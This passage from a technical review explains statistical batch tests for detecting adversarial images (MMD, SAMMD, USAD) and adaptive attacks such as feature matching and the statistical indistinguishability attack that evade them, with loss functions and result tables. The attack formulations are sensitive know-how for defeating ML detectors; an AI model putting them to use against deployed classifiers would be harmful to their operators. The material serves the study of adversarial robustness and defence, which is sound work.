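Suppose ε is 0.1 and two clean images of a 4 have a feature similarity of 0.9 and a pixel similarity of 0.6. Their kernel value is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) × 0.6 ≈ 0.55. An attacker then alters one of them so that the network classifies it as a 9. The pixel similarity is still about 0.6, but the feature similarity falls to, say, 0.1, so the kernel value drops to (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) × 0.6 ≈ 0.11. A kernel on pixels alone would give about 0.6 in both cases.

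The kernel keeps the pixel term q because a network discards information. If two different images produce the same features, a kernel that uses only features treats them as identical, so it isn't characteristic. Multiplying out the formula gives (1 − ε) · κ · q + ε · q. The squared MMD of a sum of kernels is the sum of their squared MMDs, so for any two distributions, the full kernel's squared MMD is at least ε times that of q. Since q is a Gaussian kernel on pixels, this is above zero whenever the distributions differ. The guarantee has little practical value when ε is small, because a difference that only the pixel term captures would be very hard to detect.

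Multiplying the two similarities also reveals mismatches between pixels and features. Suppose a clean batch is half 4s and half 9s, and an attack makes the network classify every 4 as a 9 and every 9 as a 4. The network still labels half the batch as 4s and half as 9s, and the pixels have hardly changed. Suppose also that feature similarity is 1 when the network classifies two images as the same digit and 0 otherwise, that pixel similarity is 0.7 for two images of the same digit and 0.5 for images of different digits, and that ε is negligible.

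| Kernel | Average similarity within each batch | Average similarity between batches | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pixels only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Features × pixels | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

Neither kernel detects the attack alone, but their product does, because an image with the pixels of a 4 and the features of a 9 is rare in clean data.

### Tuning the kernel for power

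Liu and colleagues train the whole network φ for the test, which means adjusting hundreds of thousands of parameters. SAMMD keeps the classifier as it is and adjusts only three numbers: ε and the bandwidths of the two Gaussian kernels. Both methods use the same criterion, which follows from an approximation for test power in large samples:

power ≈ Φ(√n · MMD² / s − r / (√n · s)).

In this formula, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, not the network φ. Each sample contains n inputs, and the test detects a difference when n times the estimated MMD² exceeds the threshold r. When the distributions differ, the standard deviation of the estimate is about s/√n.

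As n grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so the best kernel is roughly the one with the largest ratio MMD² / s. For example, if kernel A has an MMD² of 0.02 and an s of 0.4, its ratio is 0.05, while a kernel B with an MMD² of 0.01 and an s of 0.05 has a ratio of 0.2. Kernel B reaches the same value of the first term with a sixteenth as many inputs, even though it gives half the squared distance between the distributions.

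Maximising MMD² alone would be a mistake, because a larger MMD² doesn't always mean a better test. Multiplying every similarity by ten multiplies MMD², s and the threshold by ten, so the test gives the same verdicts. Liu and colleagues found in their experiments that maximising MMD² alone works worse.

The ratio is less reliable for small batches because it leaves out the second term. For example, if MMD² is 0.05, s is 0.2 and the threshold r is 0.45, the two terms are 5.6 and 0.1 with 500 inputs, and the test almost always raises the alarm. With 10 inputs they are 0.79 and 0.71, so tuning ignores a term nearly as large as the one it maximises, and the power is just over a half.

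### Separate data for tuning and testing

A kernel tuned to separate two samples will show some difference between them even when both are clean, since any two finite samples differ by chance. If the tester then ran the permutation test on the same samples, the real split would tend to show a larger discrepancy than the shuffled ones simply because the kernel was fitted to it. Retraining the kernel after every shuffle would remove this bias, but could mean training it thousands of times.

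Liu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data. They use one part to choose the kernel, then keep it fixed and run the test on the other part. The choice of kernel doesn't depend on the second part, so the permutation test's guarantee still holds.

Gao and colleagues do the same, using 500 clean and 500 adversarial images for tuning. A defender who copies this needs examples of an attack before the first suspicious batch arrives, and the simplest way to get them is to attack their own classifier. But the kernel with the best ratio for one attack may not be the best for another, so the test may have less power against an unfamiliar attack, though its false-alarm guarantee still holds.

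### Does dependence between adversarial images matter?

To deal with dependence, Gao and colleagues replaced the permutation test with a method called the wild bootstrap. It is easiest to understand for two samples of equal size, where the estimate of MMD² is the average over all i ≠ j of

H_ij = k(x_i, x_j) − k(y_i, x_j) − k(x_i, y_j) + k(y_i, y_j).

Swapping x_i with y_i flips the sign of H_ij, and also swapping x_j with y_j flips it back. For the points {0, 1} and {2, 3} from the earlier example, H₁₂ is 0.60, and swapping 0 and 2 makes it −0.60. One can therefore imitate a shuffle by giving each position a random sign, +1 or −1, and multiplying every H_ij by the signs of i and j.

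The wild bootstrap replaces the signs with random weights W₁, W₂, … that can be correlated with their neighbours:

W_t = e^(−1/l) · W_(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · (fresh random noise).

If nearby inputs depend on each other, nearby weights should be correlated too, so that the imitation shuffles preserve some of that dependence. The parameter l sets how far the correlation extends. With l = 20, neighbouring weights have a correlation of 0.95.

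Gao and colleagues set l to 0.2, which gives a correlation of e^(−5), or about 0.007. The weights are then almost independent, and the method barely accounts for dependence. This component therefore cannot explain much of SAMMD's good results.

*A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) developed the method for ordered series, such as measurements over time. Its result for MMD requires that dependence within each series fade faster than one over the sixth power of the distance between positions, and that the two series be independent of each other. A batch of images usually has no meaningful order, so two altered versions of the same photograph may be far apart in it and still be dependent. If the batch contains altered versions of images in the reference set, the two samples are not independent of each other.

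There is little evidence that dependence was a problem. Gao and colleagues measured a dependence score of 2.19 for clean images and 2.48 for adversarial ones, in the paper's units, which is 13% higher. But they computed the score from randomly paired subsets, which would hide much of the dependence they were worried about. If a batch of 500 contained five versions of each of 100 photographs, a randomly chosen partner would come from the same photograph only 4 times in 499. The small rise could mean that there was little dependence, or that this score was a poor way to find it.

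Dependence among adversarial images also cannot cause false alarms in the usual sense, since a false alarm happens on a clean batch. It matters more for the scientific question of whether the distributions differ, because near-duplicates might trigger an alarm even when the distributions are the same. A defender would probably still want that alarm. The practical risk is false alarms from clean queries that depend on one another, such as successive frames of a video.

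### What SAMMD detected

Gao and colleagues tested SAMMD on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they ran it against the six attacks that the untuned pixel test had missed, again with 500 images per batch by default, and it detected them much more often. They report its power on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet only in graphs.

Zhou and colleagues, a team that again includes Feng Liu, report exact figures from a later run on CIFAR-10. They used PGD with ε = 4/255, a smaller perturbation than in any of the CIFAR-10 experiments above, and averaged over 1,000 repetitions. With batches of 50 images, SAMMD flagged 83.2% of adversarial batches and 4.0% of clean ones, close to the intended 5% false-alarm rate. With 10 images, it flagged 29.2% of adversarial batches.

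These results do not show that SAMMD would have caught the attack that the pixel test missed in 2017 with 10,000 images. Neither PGD nor the version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that Gao and colleagues used searches for the smallest L2 change.

A rough calculation shows why features might have helped even there. On pixels, MMD could be no larger than the average size of the change divided by the bandwidth, which limited squared MMD to 0.00013. Suppose an attack must move an image by 1.5 in the penultimate layer, as in the earlier example, and two unrelated images are about 10 apart in that layer. With a bandwidth of 10, the limit on squared MMD is (1.5 / 10)² = 0.0225, about 170 times higher. The real value may be well below this limit, but it has much more room to rise above chance variation.

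### Which layer separates the distributions best

SAMMD uses the penultimate layer mainly because Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between clean and adversarial images peaked at that layer in ResNet-18. Ma and colleagues had seen a similar trend in local intrinsic dimensionality.

A larger MMD at one layer doesn't necessarily mean a test there has more power, because the variation of the estimate matters as much as the distance, as kernels A and B showed. The MMD also depends on how well the bandwidth fits the scale of a layer's numbers, and that scale can differ greatly between layers. Comparing MMD² / s across layers, with the bandwidth tuned separately for each, would be a better way for a defender to choose which layer to test.

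### What made the difference?

Gao and colleagues compared SAMMD with several tests that lack some of its parts:

| Test | What the kernel compares | How the tester sets the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | Pixels | Leaves the bandwidth untuned |
| Tuned Gaussian kernel | Pixels | Chooses the bandwidth for power |
| Deep kernel | Features from a network trained for the test, and pixels | Trains the network and the other parameters for power |
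| Gaussian kernel on features | Penultimate layer of the classifier | Leaves the bandwidth untuned |
| SAMMD | Penultimate layer of the classifier, and pixels | Chooses ε and both bandwidths for power |

SAMMD was the most powerful of the five tests. But the tuned Gaussian kernel and the deep kernel also detected more attacks than the original test, without using the attacked classifier. The original test therefore failed partly because of its kernel, not only because it compared pixels. Carlini and Wagner, who had blamed raw pixels, could not have seen this without trying other bandwidths.

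A classifier computes its features from the pixels alone, so if two sets of images have the same pixel distribution, they also have the same feature distribution. If the pixel distributions differ, features can make the difference easier to detect with a limited number of inputs.

The comparison between SAMMD and the deep kernel is the most informative about features, because the two use the same formula and tuning criterion and differ mainly in where φ comes from. The deep kernel has to learn from the tuning images which aspects of an image to compare. SAMMD takes them from a classifier that has already learned from a much larger set of labelled images, and whose errors are what the attacker is trying to cause. Zhou and colleagues report that SAMMD significantly outperforms the deep kernel, which supports using the classifier's features.

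SAMMD's advantage over the untuned Gaussian kernel on features is harder to interpret, because SAMMD both tunes the kernel and includes pixels. Either difference could be the cause.

SAMMD's kernel could also be improved. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues with 50 images, SAMMD had a power of 83%, while MMD-DUAL, which combines several kernels, had a power of 100%. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE also did better than SAMMD. One reached 100% and the other about 91%, but two tables with apparently identical settings differ on which was which, so one table may have its labels swapped.

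### A trained detector as an MMD test

Many of the single-input detectors described earlier train a classifier to separate clean from adversarial inputs. Liu and colleagues prove that using such a classifier as a two-sample test is almost a special case of MMD. Let f(x) be the classifier's score, positive if it labels x clean. Define a kernel that equals ¼ when both inputs have a positive score and 0 otherwise. The MMD with this kernel is then exactly

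|accuracy − ½|,

where the accuracy is the average of the classifier's success rates on the two distributions. A classifier that does no better than guessing gives an MMD of zero.

The result shows how a detector that is weak on single images can be useful on a batch. The extra-class detector that Carlini and Wagner tested on CIFAR-10 caught 70% of adversarial images but also rejected 40% of clean ones, so it is useless for judging one image at a time. Its accuracy is (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.65, so the MMD is 0.15. In a batch of 100, it would reject about 70 images if all were adversarial and about 40 if all were clean. The standard deviation is about 5 images in either case, so a defender could easily tell the two batches apart, at least until the attacker adapted.

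Counting rejections loses information, since an image that barely counts as clean contributes as much as one that is clearly clean. A variant compares the average scores of the two batches instead, which is MMD with the kernel f(x) · f(y). Liu and colleagues found that deep kernels still did better. The classifier learns one function from the training data and applies it unchanged to the test data, while a deep kernel learns a representation from the training data, and MMD then finds the function that best separates the test samples.

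### Why scores from other detectors raised false alarms

Gao and colleagues combined MMD with two statistics that earlier detectors had computed from hidden layers, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and Mahalanobis features. Both versions flagged clean data as adversarial too often.

The likely cause is that these scores depend on more than the image itself. A permutation test controls false alarms because, when both batches are clean, any input could equally well have been in either batch. This fails if the defender uses one batch but not the other to help compute the scores.

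The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, depends on class means and a matrix Σ that the defender estimates from training images. The training images are slightly closer to the estimated means than new images are, because the defender computed the means from them. If the features are exactly Gaussian, with 512 numbers per image, and the defender uses 50,000 training images from ten classes, the squared distance averages 512 for the training images and about 517.5 for new clean images.

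The gap is only 1%, but it is large enough to cause false alarms in a batch test. The squared distance varies between images with a standard deviation of about 32, so the difference between the averages of two batches of 500 has a standard deviation of about 2. The gap of 5.5 is 2.7 times that standard deviation. If the reference batch consists of training images, a test for a difference in averages at the 0.05 level would flag roughly three out of four clean batches. The gap is likely to be larger with a real network, because the network was fitted to the training images.

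LID has a similar weakness because an image's score depends on the sample of clean images in which the defender looks for neighbours. If the defender scores a whole batch against one sample, an unusual sample shifts all the scores together. The scores are then not independent, and two clean batches scored against different samples can appear to differ.

In both cases, the defender could restore the balance by setting aside a third collection of clean images and using it to score both batches. Both this collection and the reference images would have to be absent from the network's training data.

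## Can an attacker make internal features look natural too?

An attacker can, to a large extent, make internal features look natural. To make a network classify a 4 as a 9, the attacker has to change the image's internal features, but the new features can resemble those of an ordinary 9. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers built attacks designed to do this, which got past most of the detectors described so far, including SAMMD when it had only a few hundred images to test. Detection worked better when the attacker lacked access to the network or when the defender had far more images.

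These attacks are adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that if the defender changes the defence after an evaluation, an adaptive attack must account for the new version.

### Adding the detector to the attacker's loss

Carlini and Wagner did not need an adaptive attack to beat kernel density on CIFAR-10, where their ordinary attack usually raised an image's density. On MNIST, kernel density did catch the ordinary attack, so they added a second penalty to its loss:

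‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)), where ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log K(x′) − τ, 0).

Here ℓ is the penalty for failing to fool the classifier, and K is the kernel density. Carlini and Wagner set τ to the median of −log K over the training images, so the second penalty disappears once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training digits, meaning its features look more typical than theirs. The attack succeeded, but the average L2 size of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing.

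Other detectors raised the size of the perturbation by different amounts:

| Detector | Data | Average L2 size without the detector | Average L2 size with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Metzen and colleagues' second network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | about 0.22 | 1.1 |

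When Carlini and Wagner directly attacked the network with the extra class, they succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger. They concluded that detectors based on a second neural network or extra layers were the least effective of the ten they studied. An attacker who can fool one network can plausibly fool two at once.

The dropout detector was harder to evade. Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and the uncertainty score into a single function and attacked it, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. They traced the problem to the uncertainty score, which depends on softmax outputs instead of logits.

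They then left the uncertainty score out of the loss. Instead, they looked for an image that many versions of the network, each with different units switched off, would all assign to the target class. If all the versions agree, the uncertainty is automatically low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 were still invisible to people, and Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence they had not completely broken. (They also say that it required the largest perturbations of any defence they tested, but on MNIST their own figure for kernel density is higher.)

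The failed first attempt matters for judging later work. Had they stopped there, dropout would have seemed to withstand an adaptive attack.

They report no adaptive attack on the detector that uses principal components of hidden layers. That detector had already done badly against the ordinary attack, so an attacker would not need to adapt.

Keeping the details of a detector secret gave little protection. To test this for the detector that adds an extra class, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a network on each half, and used one network to attack the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average perturbation of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had the extra class. Against the kernel density detector, an attacker with 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge, even though the defender had used only the other 95%. Against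 the dropout detector on MNIST, 90% of the adversarial images also fooled a second network, rising to 98% when the average perturbation grew to 4.23.

### Copying the features of one natural image

An attacker can also imitate natural features without knowing which statistic the detector uses. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2015) showed this by altering an image imperceptibly so that its internal representation closely resembled that of a natural image from a different class. The paper appeared a year before Li and Li published their hidden-layer detector.

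The attacker picks a natural image g of the wrong class, called the guide, and minimises

‖F(x′) − F(g)‖²,

where F gives the features at a chosen layer. If the features matched exactly, everything the network computed from them would match too, including the predicted class. So would any detection score that depends only on those features. The kernel density and the Mahalanobis distance at that layer, for instance, would be the same as for the guide, which is a natural image. In practice the match is only approximate, but that is often enough.

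In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used this approach against several detectors. They circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, which had appeared at leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the original evaluations had included an adaptive attack, but one that was too weak.

One of the thirteen was the detector from *The Odds Are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), which adds random noise to an input and measures how the logits change. Among standard attacks, it catches PGD images because the network classifies them with unusual confidence, and Carlini–Wagner images because they lie so close to a class boundary that a little noise often changes the answer. A natural image usually has neither trait, so an adversarial image that copies a natural image's logits tends to avoid both.

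Roth and colleagues claimed that their detector caught 71.4% of adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues then created adversarial images whose logits matched those of a natural image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these images using one source of noise and 10% using ten. When they also kept the logits matched under noise, the detector caught none, and the attack fooled the classifier every time.

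The same idea worked on Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's generative classifier, which has its own detection step. The CIFAR-10 version takes the features of a VGG network as input. Matching those features to those of a natural image from another class defeated both the classifier and the detector every time.

### SAMMD's own adaptive tests

A batch detector poses a different problem, because the images have to look natural as a group. When Gao and colleagues introduced SAMMD, they tested it against two adaptive attacks:

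- The first minimised the ratio MMD² / s, the same quantity that SAMMD maximises when it tunes its kernel. Of the resulting images, 89.08% fooled the classifier.
- The second minimised the same ratio while also trying to cause misclassification. Of these images, 61.34% fooled the classifier.

An ordinary PGD attack had fooled the classifier 100% of the time. SAMMD still detected both adaptive attacks, and Gao and colleagues concluded that trying to evade the test makes an attack less effective against the classifier.

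They also argued that SAMMD should be hard to evade because it tunes its kernel on part of the suspect data, after the attacker has made the images. The attacker therefore cannot know the final kernel and can only target a version with fixed parameters.

These attacks appear to have been weak. Adding misclassification as a goal should make more images fool the classifier, but the share that did fell from 89% to 61%. The first attack aimed only to evade the test, yet it did so less often than unaltered clean images, which evade the test about 95% of the time.

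The choice of loss may explain this. The unbiased estimate of MMD² can be negative, so minimising the ratio does not stop when the two sets match. The attack may have kept changing the images past that point, which would create a new difference that a retuned kernel could detect.

The argument about tuning is also incomplete, because tuning helps the defender find a difference between the distributions only if that difference is large enough to detect. An attacker who makes the distributions more alike can weaken the test for many kernels at once, without knowing which one the defender will choose.

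### Matching a whole distribution

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*. They first confirmed that SAMMD works well against attackers who ignore it. On a ResNet-50 classifier for CIFAR-10, it detected three standard attacks every time when given 30 to 50 adversarial images.

One of the three, DDN, looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the network's answer, as the original Carlini–Wagner attack does. Its perturbations averaged 0.18 in L2 size, about the same as Carlini and Wagner's on an undefended network. SAMMD detected DDN with 40 images, while the pixel test had failed to detect the Carlini–Wagner attack with 10,000. The two experiments used different networks and attacks, but the comparison suggests that SAMMD would probably have detected the 2017 attack too.

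Kaya and colleagues then built the statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA). It alters a whole set of images together to minimise

γ · MMD(features of the guide images, features of the altered images) + the sum of the classification losses.

The classification losses push each image towards its target class. The guide images are natural images that the network already assigns to the target classes, so the attack moves the features of altered 4s towards those of ordinary 9s. The weight γ sets how much concealment matters compared with fooling the classifier. In their main experiments, Kaya and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.03.

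When the attack matched only the penultimate layer, it still fooled the classifier nearly every time, and SAMMD's detection rate with 100 images fell to 1%. But an MMD test on a single other layer, also with 100 images, detected the attack 80% to 100% of the time at layers up to the 14th. When the attack matched the 5th layer instead, the detection rate was 3% at that layer but 100% at the 14th.

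Kaya and colleagues therefore used the sum of the MMD over all layers in their attack. This version fooled the classifier 97% of the time. With 100 images, no layer had a detection rate above 3%. SAMMD detected less than 1% of batches.

These rates are at or below the false-alarm rate the tests allow, so at this batch size the tests had no useful power. Results with 300 images were similar on most of the networks they tried:

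| Data | Network | Attack success rate | Highest detection rate at any layer | SAMMD detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 97% | 7% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 94% | 4% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 100% | 9% | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | VGG-16 | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 100% | 6% | 2% |

The fourth column gives the highest of many rates, so values slightly above 5% are expected by chance. The main exception is VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where SAMMD kept some power.

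The attack did not depend on the defender using MMD. Kaya and colleagues also tried a trained classifier as the two-sample test. With 300 images for testing and 300 more for training, its detection rate was at most 6%.

They used the same method against a detector designed to flag changes in incoming data. With 100 images of each aircraft, the detector always flagged a switch from photographs of the Boeing 737 to photographs of the Boeing 747. After they altered the 747 photographs so that their internal features matched those of the 737 photographs, it never flagged the switch, even with 300 images of each.

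### Why copying single images does not fool a batch test

The older method of copying one guide image at a time did not work against batch tests. Kaya and colleagues used it to evade detection at the penultimate layer, but the average detection rate across layers was still 79% with 100 images. When they tried to match all layers at once, the average was 78%, and at least one layer still detected every batch.

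One reason is that two images can have similar features at one layer and very different features at another. Kaya and colleagues ranked pictures of horses by their distance from a picture of a ship, and compared the rankings at different layers. The correlation was 0.77 between the rankings at the 2nd and 5th layers, but only 0.16 between those at the 2nd and 14th. An altered image that is close to its guide at one layer may therefore be far from it at another.

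SIA avoids this problem because it compares sets, so an adversarial image does not have to resemble the same natural image at every layer. In one example, the attack made a network classify a picture of a candle as a bow tie. The natural image with the most similar features showed an orange at the 7th layer, a lampshade at the 12th and a bow tie at the 17th.

### The trade-off between success and concealment

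The attacker cannot always have both a high success rate and good concealment. Kaya and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 by changing γ:

| Weight on concealment (γ) | Attack success rate | SAMMD detection rate with 300 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

At the middle setting, SIA's success rate fell by only 3 percentage points, and the attack mostly escaped detection. Gao and colleagues were right that evading the test makes an attack less effective, but they overestimated by how much. Their second attack lost almost 39 points and was still detectable.

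The trade-off is worse for the attacker if the defender has trained the network on adversarial examples, which makes its answers less sensitive to small changes. Against such a network, SIA succeeded only 42% of the time with the usual limit of 0.03, and SAMMD detected 37% of batches of 300. Raising the limit to 0.07 increased the success rate to 82% and the detection rate to 46%. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' observation that it is hard to match the logits of another class on networks trained this way. Making the classifier more robust can therefore also make attacks easier to detect.

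### More images for the defender

SAMMD regained much of its power against SIA when Kaya and colleagues gave it more data. With 1,000 adversarial images for the test and another 1,000 for tuning the kernel, it detected 78% of batches at a false-alarm rate of 4%. The best single-layer test detected only 27%, at a false-alarm rate of about 8%.

So the attack had reduced the difference between the two distributions but not eliminated it. SAMMD detected standard attacks every time with 50 images, but the defender needed at least 20 times as many for this attack. By the square-root rule, a test with 20 times as many images can detect a distance about 4.5 times smaller.

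Kaya and colleagues doubt this is practical because a defender may never see 2,000 adversarial images. A service that receives millions of queries could collect that many, but the attacker could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

### Attacking an unknown network

All the SIA results so far assume that the attacker has full access to the network. Kaya and colleagues also created images on one network and used them against another, with tests that read the second network's features:

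| Network used to create the images | Network attacked | Attack success rate | Highest detection rate, 50 images | Highest detection rate, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Another ResNet-50 | 46% | 19% | 84% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 24% | 21% | 89% |
| ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | 41% | 41% | 94% |
| VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 | 46% | 60% | 99% |

The attack succeeded less often and was detected more often, even when the two networks had the same design. In that case, its success rate fell from 97% to 46%, and the highest detection rate with 100 images rose from 3% to 84%. An image whose features look natural in one network can have abnormal features in another that was trained separately.

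SIA was still harder to detect than PGD. When PGD had a similar success rate, tests on the attacked network detected it at least 99% of the time with only 50 images. Kaya and colleagues suggest combining SIA with methods that help attacks transfer between networks, so these figures may understate what a determined attacker could do.

### Four single-input detectors

The images that Kaya and colleagues made to fool batch tests also did well against detectors that judge one image at a time. They tested four:

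- Kernel density.
- I-Defender, which models the features of each class as a mixture of Gaussian distributions.
- *The Odds Are Odd*.
- JTLA, which combines statistics from several layers.

The table shows the share of clean images that each detector wrongly flags when the defender sets its threshold to catch 95% of adversarial images. A detector that guesses at random would flag 95% of clean images.

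| Detector | False alarms against PGD | False alarms against SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% |
| *The Odds Are Odd* | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% |

Kaya and colleagues did not adapt the attack to any of these detectors. This makes the result more worrying for defenders, because a tailored attack could do even better.

Kernel density did no better than guessing, but the other detectors did slightly better. On a second measure, which considers only false-alarm rates below 20%, a random detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. *The Odds Are Odd* scored 0.65 against SIA, only slightly less than its 0.71 against PGD. JTLA is a weak test of SIA because it had already done badly against PGD, though it scored over 0.9 against DDN.

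### Does a robust detector imply a robust classifier?

Each of these experiments defeats particular detectors, and someone could always propose a new one. Tramèr (2021) gives a more general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proves that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier, which researchers have long found difficult.

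The proof depends on a strict definition of robustness. The detector either classifies or rejects each input. It is robust at distance ε for a clean image x if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies each input within ε of x, not just those produced by a fixed list of attacks.

The new classifier uses such a detector as follows:

1. If the detector accepts an input and gives it a class, return that class.
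2. If the detector rejects the input, search all points within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that point's class.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, and the detector rejects the result. The search will find an accepted point, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of the attacked input. Any accepted point it finds is within ε/2 of the attacked input and therefore within ε of x. The detector gives no wrong answers within that distance, so the point's class is correct.

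A number line shows why the distance has to be halved. Suppose a clean 4 is at 0 and ε is 2. The detector classifies inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 as 4s, rejects other inputs up to a distance of 2 from the clean 4, and classifies anything farther away as a 9. If the attacker moves the 4 to 0.9, the classifier searches from −0.1 to 1.9, and the only inputs the detector accepts there are ones it classifies as 4s. If the attacker moves it to 1.5, the classifier searches from 0.5 to 2.5 and may find a 9.

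Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can detect about twice as many errors as they can correct. He also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε.

The new classifier is impractical because, for a neural network, the search in the second step is an optimisation problem too hard to solve reliably. The theorem therefore shows only that a fast, robust detector would imply a robust classifier that may be extremely slow, and it does not rule out such a detector.

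Tramèr argues that even a slow robust classifier would be surprising. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and the evidence he cites suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computing power would help, so this part of the argument is a judgement about plausibility.

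He used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. These are some of the figures for detectors discussed above:

| Detector | Data | Largest perturbation | Robust accuracy implied by the results | Best existing classifier at half that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
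| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds Are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The 56% figure for JTLA is 100% minus 5% for errors on clean images, 19% for missed attacks and 20% for false alarms. Its inventors tested it against an adaptive attack, but Tramèr considers that attack almost certainly too weak. On MNIST, they allowed perturbations of up to 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that much freedom could often replace a 4 with a real 9, which no detector could recognise as an attack.

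Most of the other researchers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treats their results as estimates of performance against the worst possible attack, though some of the researchers had claimed less.

A detector can also pass this check and still fail. *The Odds Are Odd* is one of the two detectors whose results did not imply an implausibly good classifier, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero at the same perturbation size.

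### Why the theorem does not settle the batch case

Tramèr's definition applies to detectors that check one input at a time. The MMD test does not identify which images in a batch are adversarial, so the classifier in the proof could not use it to choose which nearby images to rely on.

The theorem does not show that it is hard to detect batches in which all or many of the images are adversarial, which is the task MMD tests are designed for. Applying the theorem to batches would mean treating a whole batch as a single input and its list of labels as a single class. The detector would then have to classify every image in a clean batch correctly. A network with 94% accuracy would do this for only about 5% of batches of 50, if its errors were independent. The detector would also have to raise the alarm whenever even one altered image in a batch received the wrong label, and no MMD test is claimed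 to do that.

Batch detection should also remain possible in principle. The classifier still makes far more errors on SIA's images than on clean ones, so the two distributions differ, and a consistent test will detect the attack if the batch is large enough. SIA can raise the number of images needed from dozens to more than a thousand, but nobody has established how much further an attacker could raise it.

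## Can newer statistics detect attacks from fewer inputs?

Newer statistics can detect ordinary attacks from far fewer inputs than SAMMD needs. On CIFAR-10, SAMMD caught most batches of 50 PGD images but fewer than a third of batches of 10. USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2026, detected every batch of 10. It was less effective against attackers who knew about it.

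Small batches matter because a defender has to wait for a batch to fill before testing it, and the attacker decides how many inputs to send. USAD uses two other statistics in place of MMD on features. Both use the penultimate layer of the attacked classifier, as SAMMD does.

### How widely the features spread

The first statistic, variance discrepancy (VD), compares how widely the features of two batches spread. Write f(x) for the features of input x and k for a Gaussian kernel on features. The feature spread of a distribution p is

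V(p) = average k(f(x), f(x)) − average k(f(x), f(x′)).

With a Gaussian kernel, V is 1 minus the average similarity between two different inputs. It is close to 0 for a tight cluster and close to 1 for widely scattered features. The statistic is

VD = (V(p) − V(q))².

Zhou and colleagues expected attacks to change the spread of the features because attacks push inputs away from the surface near which clean data lie, an idea they take from Feinman and colleagues and from Ma and colleagues. The spread may increase or decrease, and squaring the change makes both count.

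In the earlier four-point example, VD detects a difference in spread that MMD misses. The reference sample {0, 1} has an average similarity of 0.6065, so its V is 0.3935. The suspect sample {−1, 2} has the same centre but is wider, with a similarity of 0.0111 and a V of 0.9889. VD is therefore 0.5954² ≈ 0.35, while the estimated MMD² is −0.12. If the suspect sample is {2, 3} instead, the estimated MMD² is 0.77, but VD is 0 because both pairs are equally tight, and the same would be true of a pure shift of any size.

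### How the features react to noise

The second statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures how unstable each image's features are. For each image, the defender:

1. Makes 200 copies and adds different random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 1/255 per pixel value.
2. Computes the features of every copy.
3. Records how the features vary together across the copies, in a covariance matrix.

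The defender then has one matrix per image and uses MMD to compare the matrices of the two batches. So one of the two statistics is an MMD computed on a different representation of the images.

Zhou and colleagues expected adversarial images to be more sensitive to noise because attacks tend to leave them near a class boundary. *The Odds Are Odd* had already applied the same idea to the logits of individual images.

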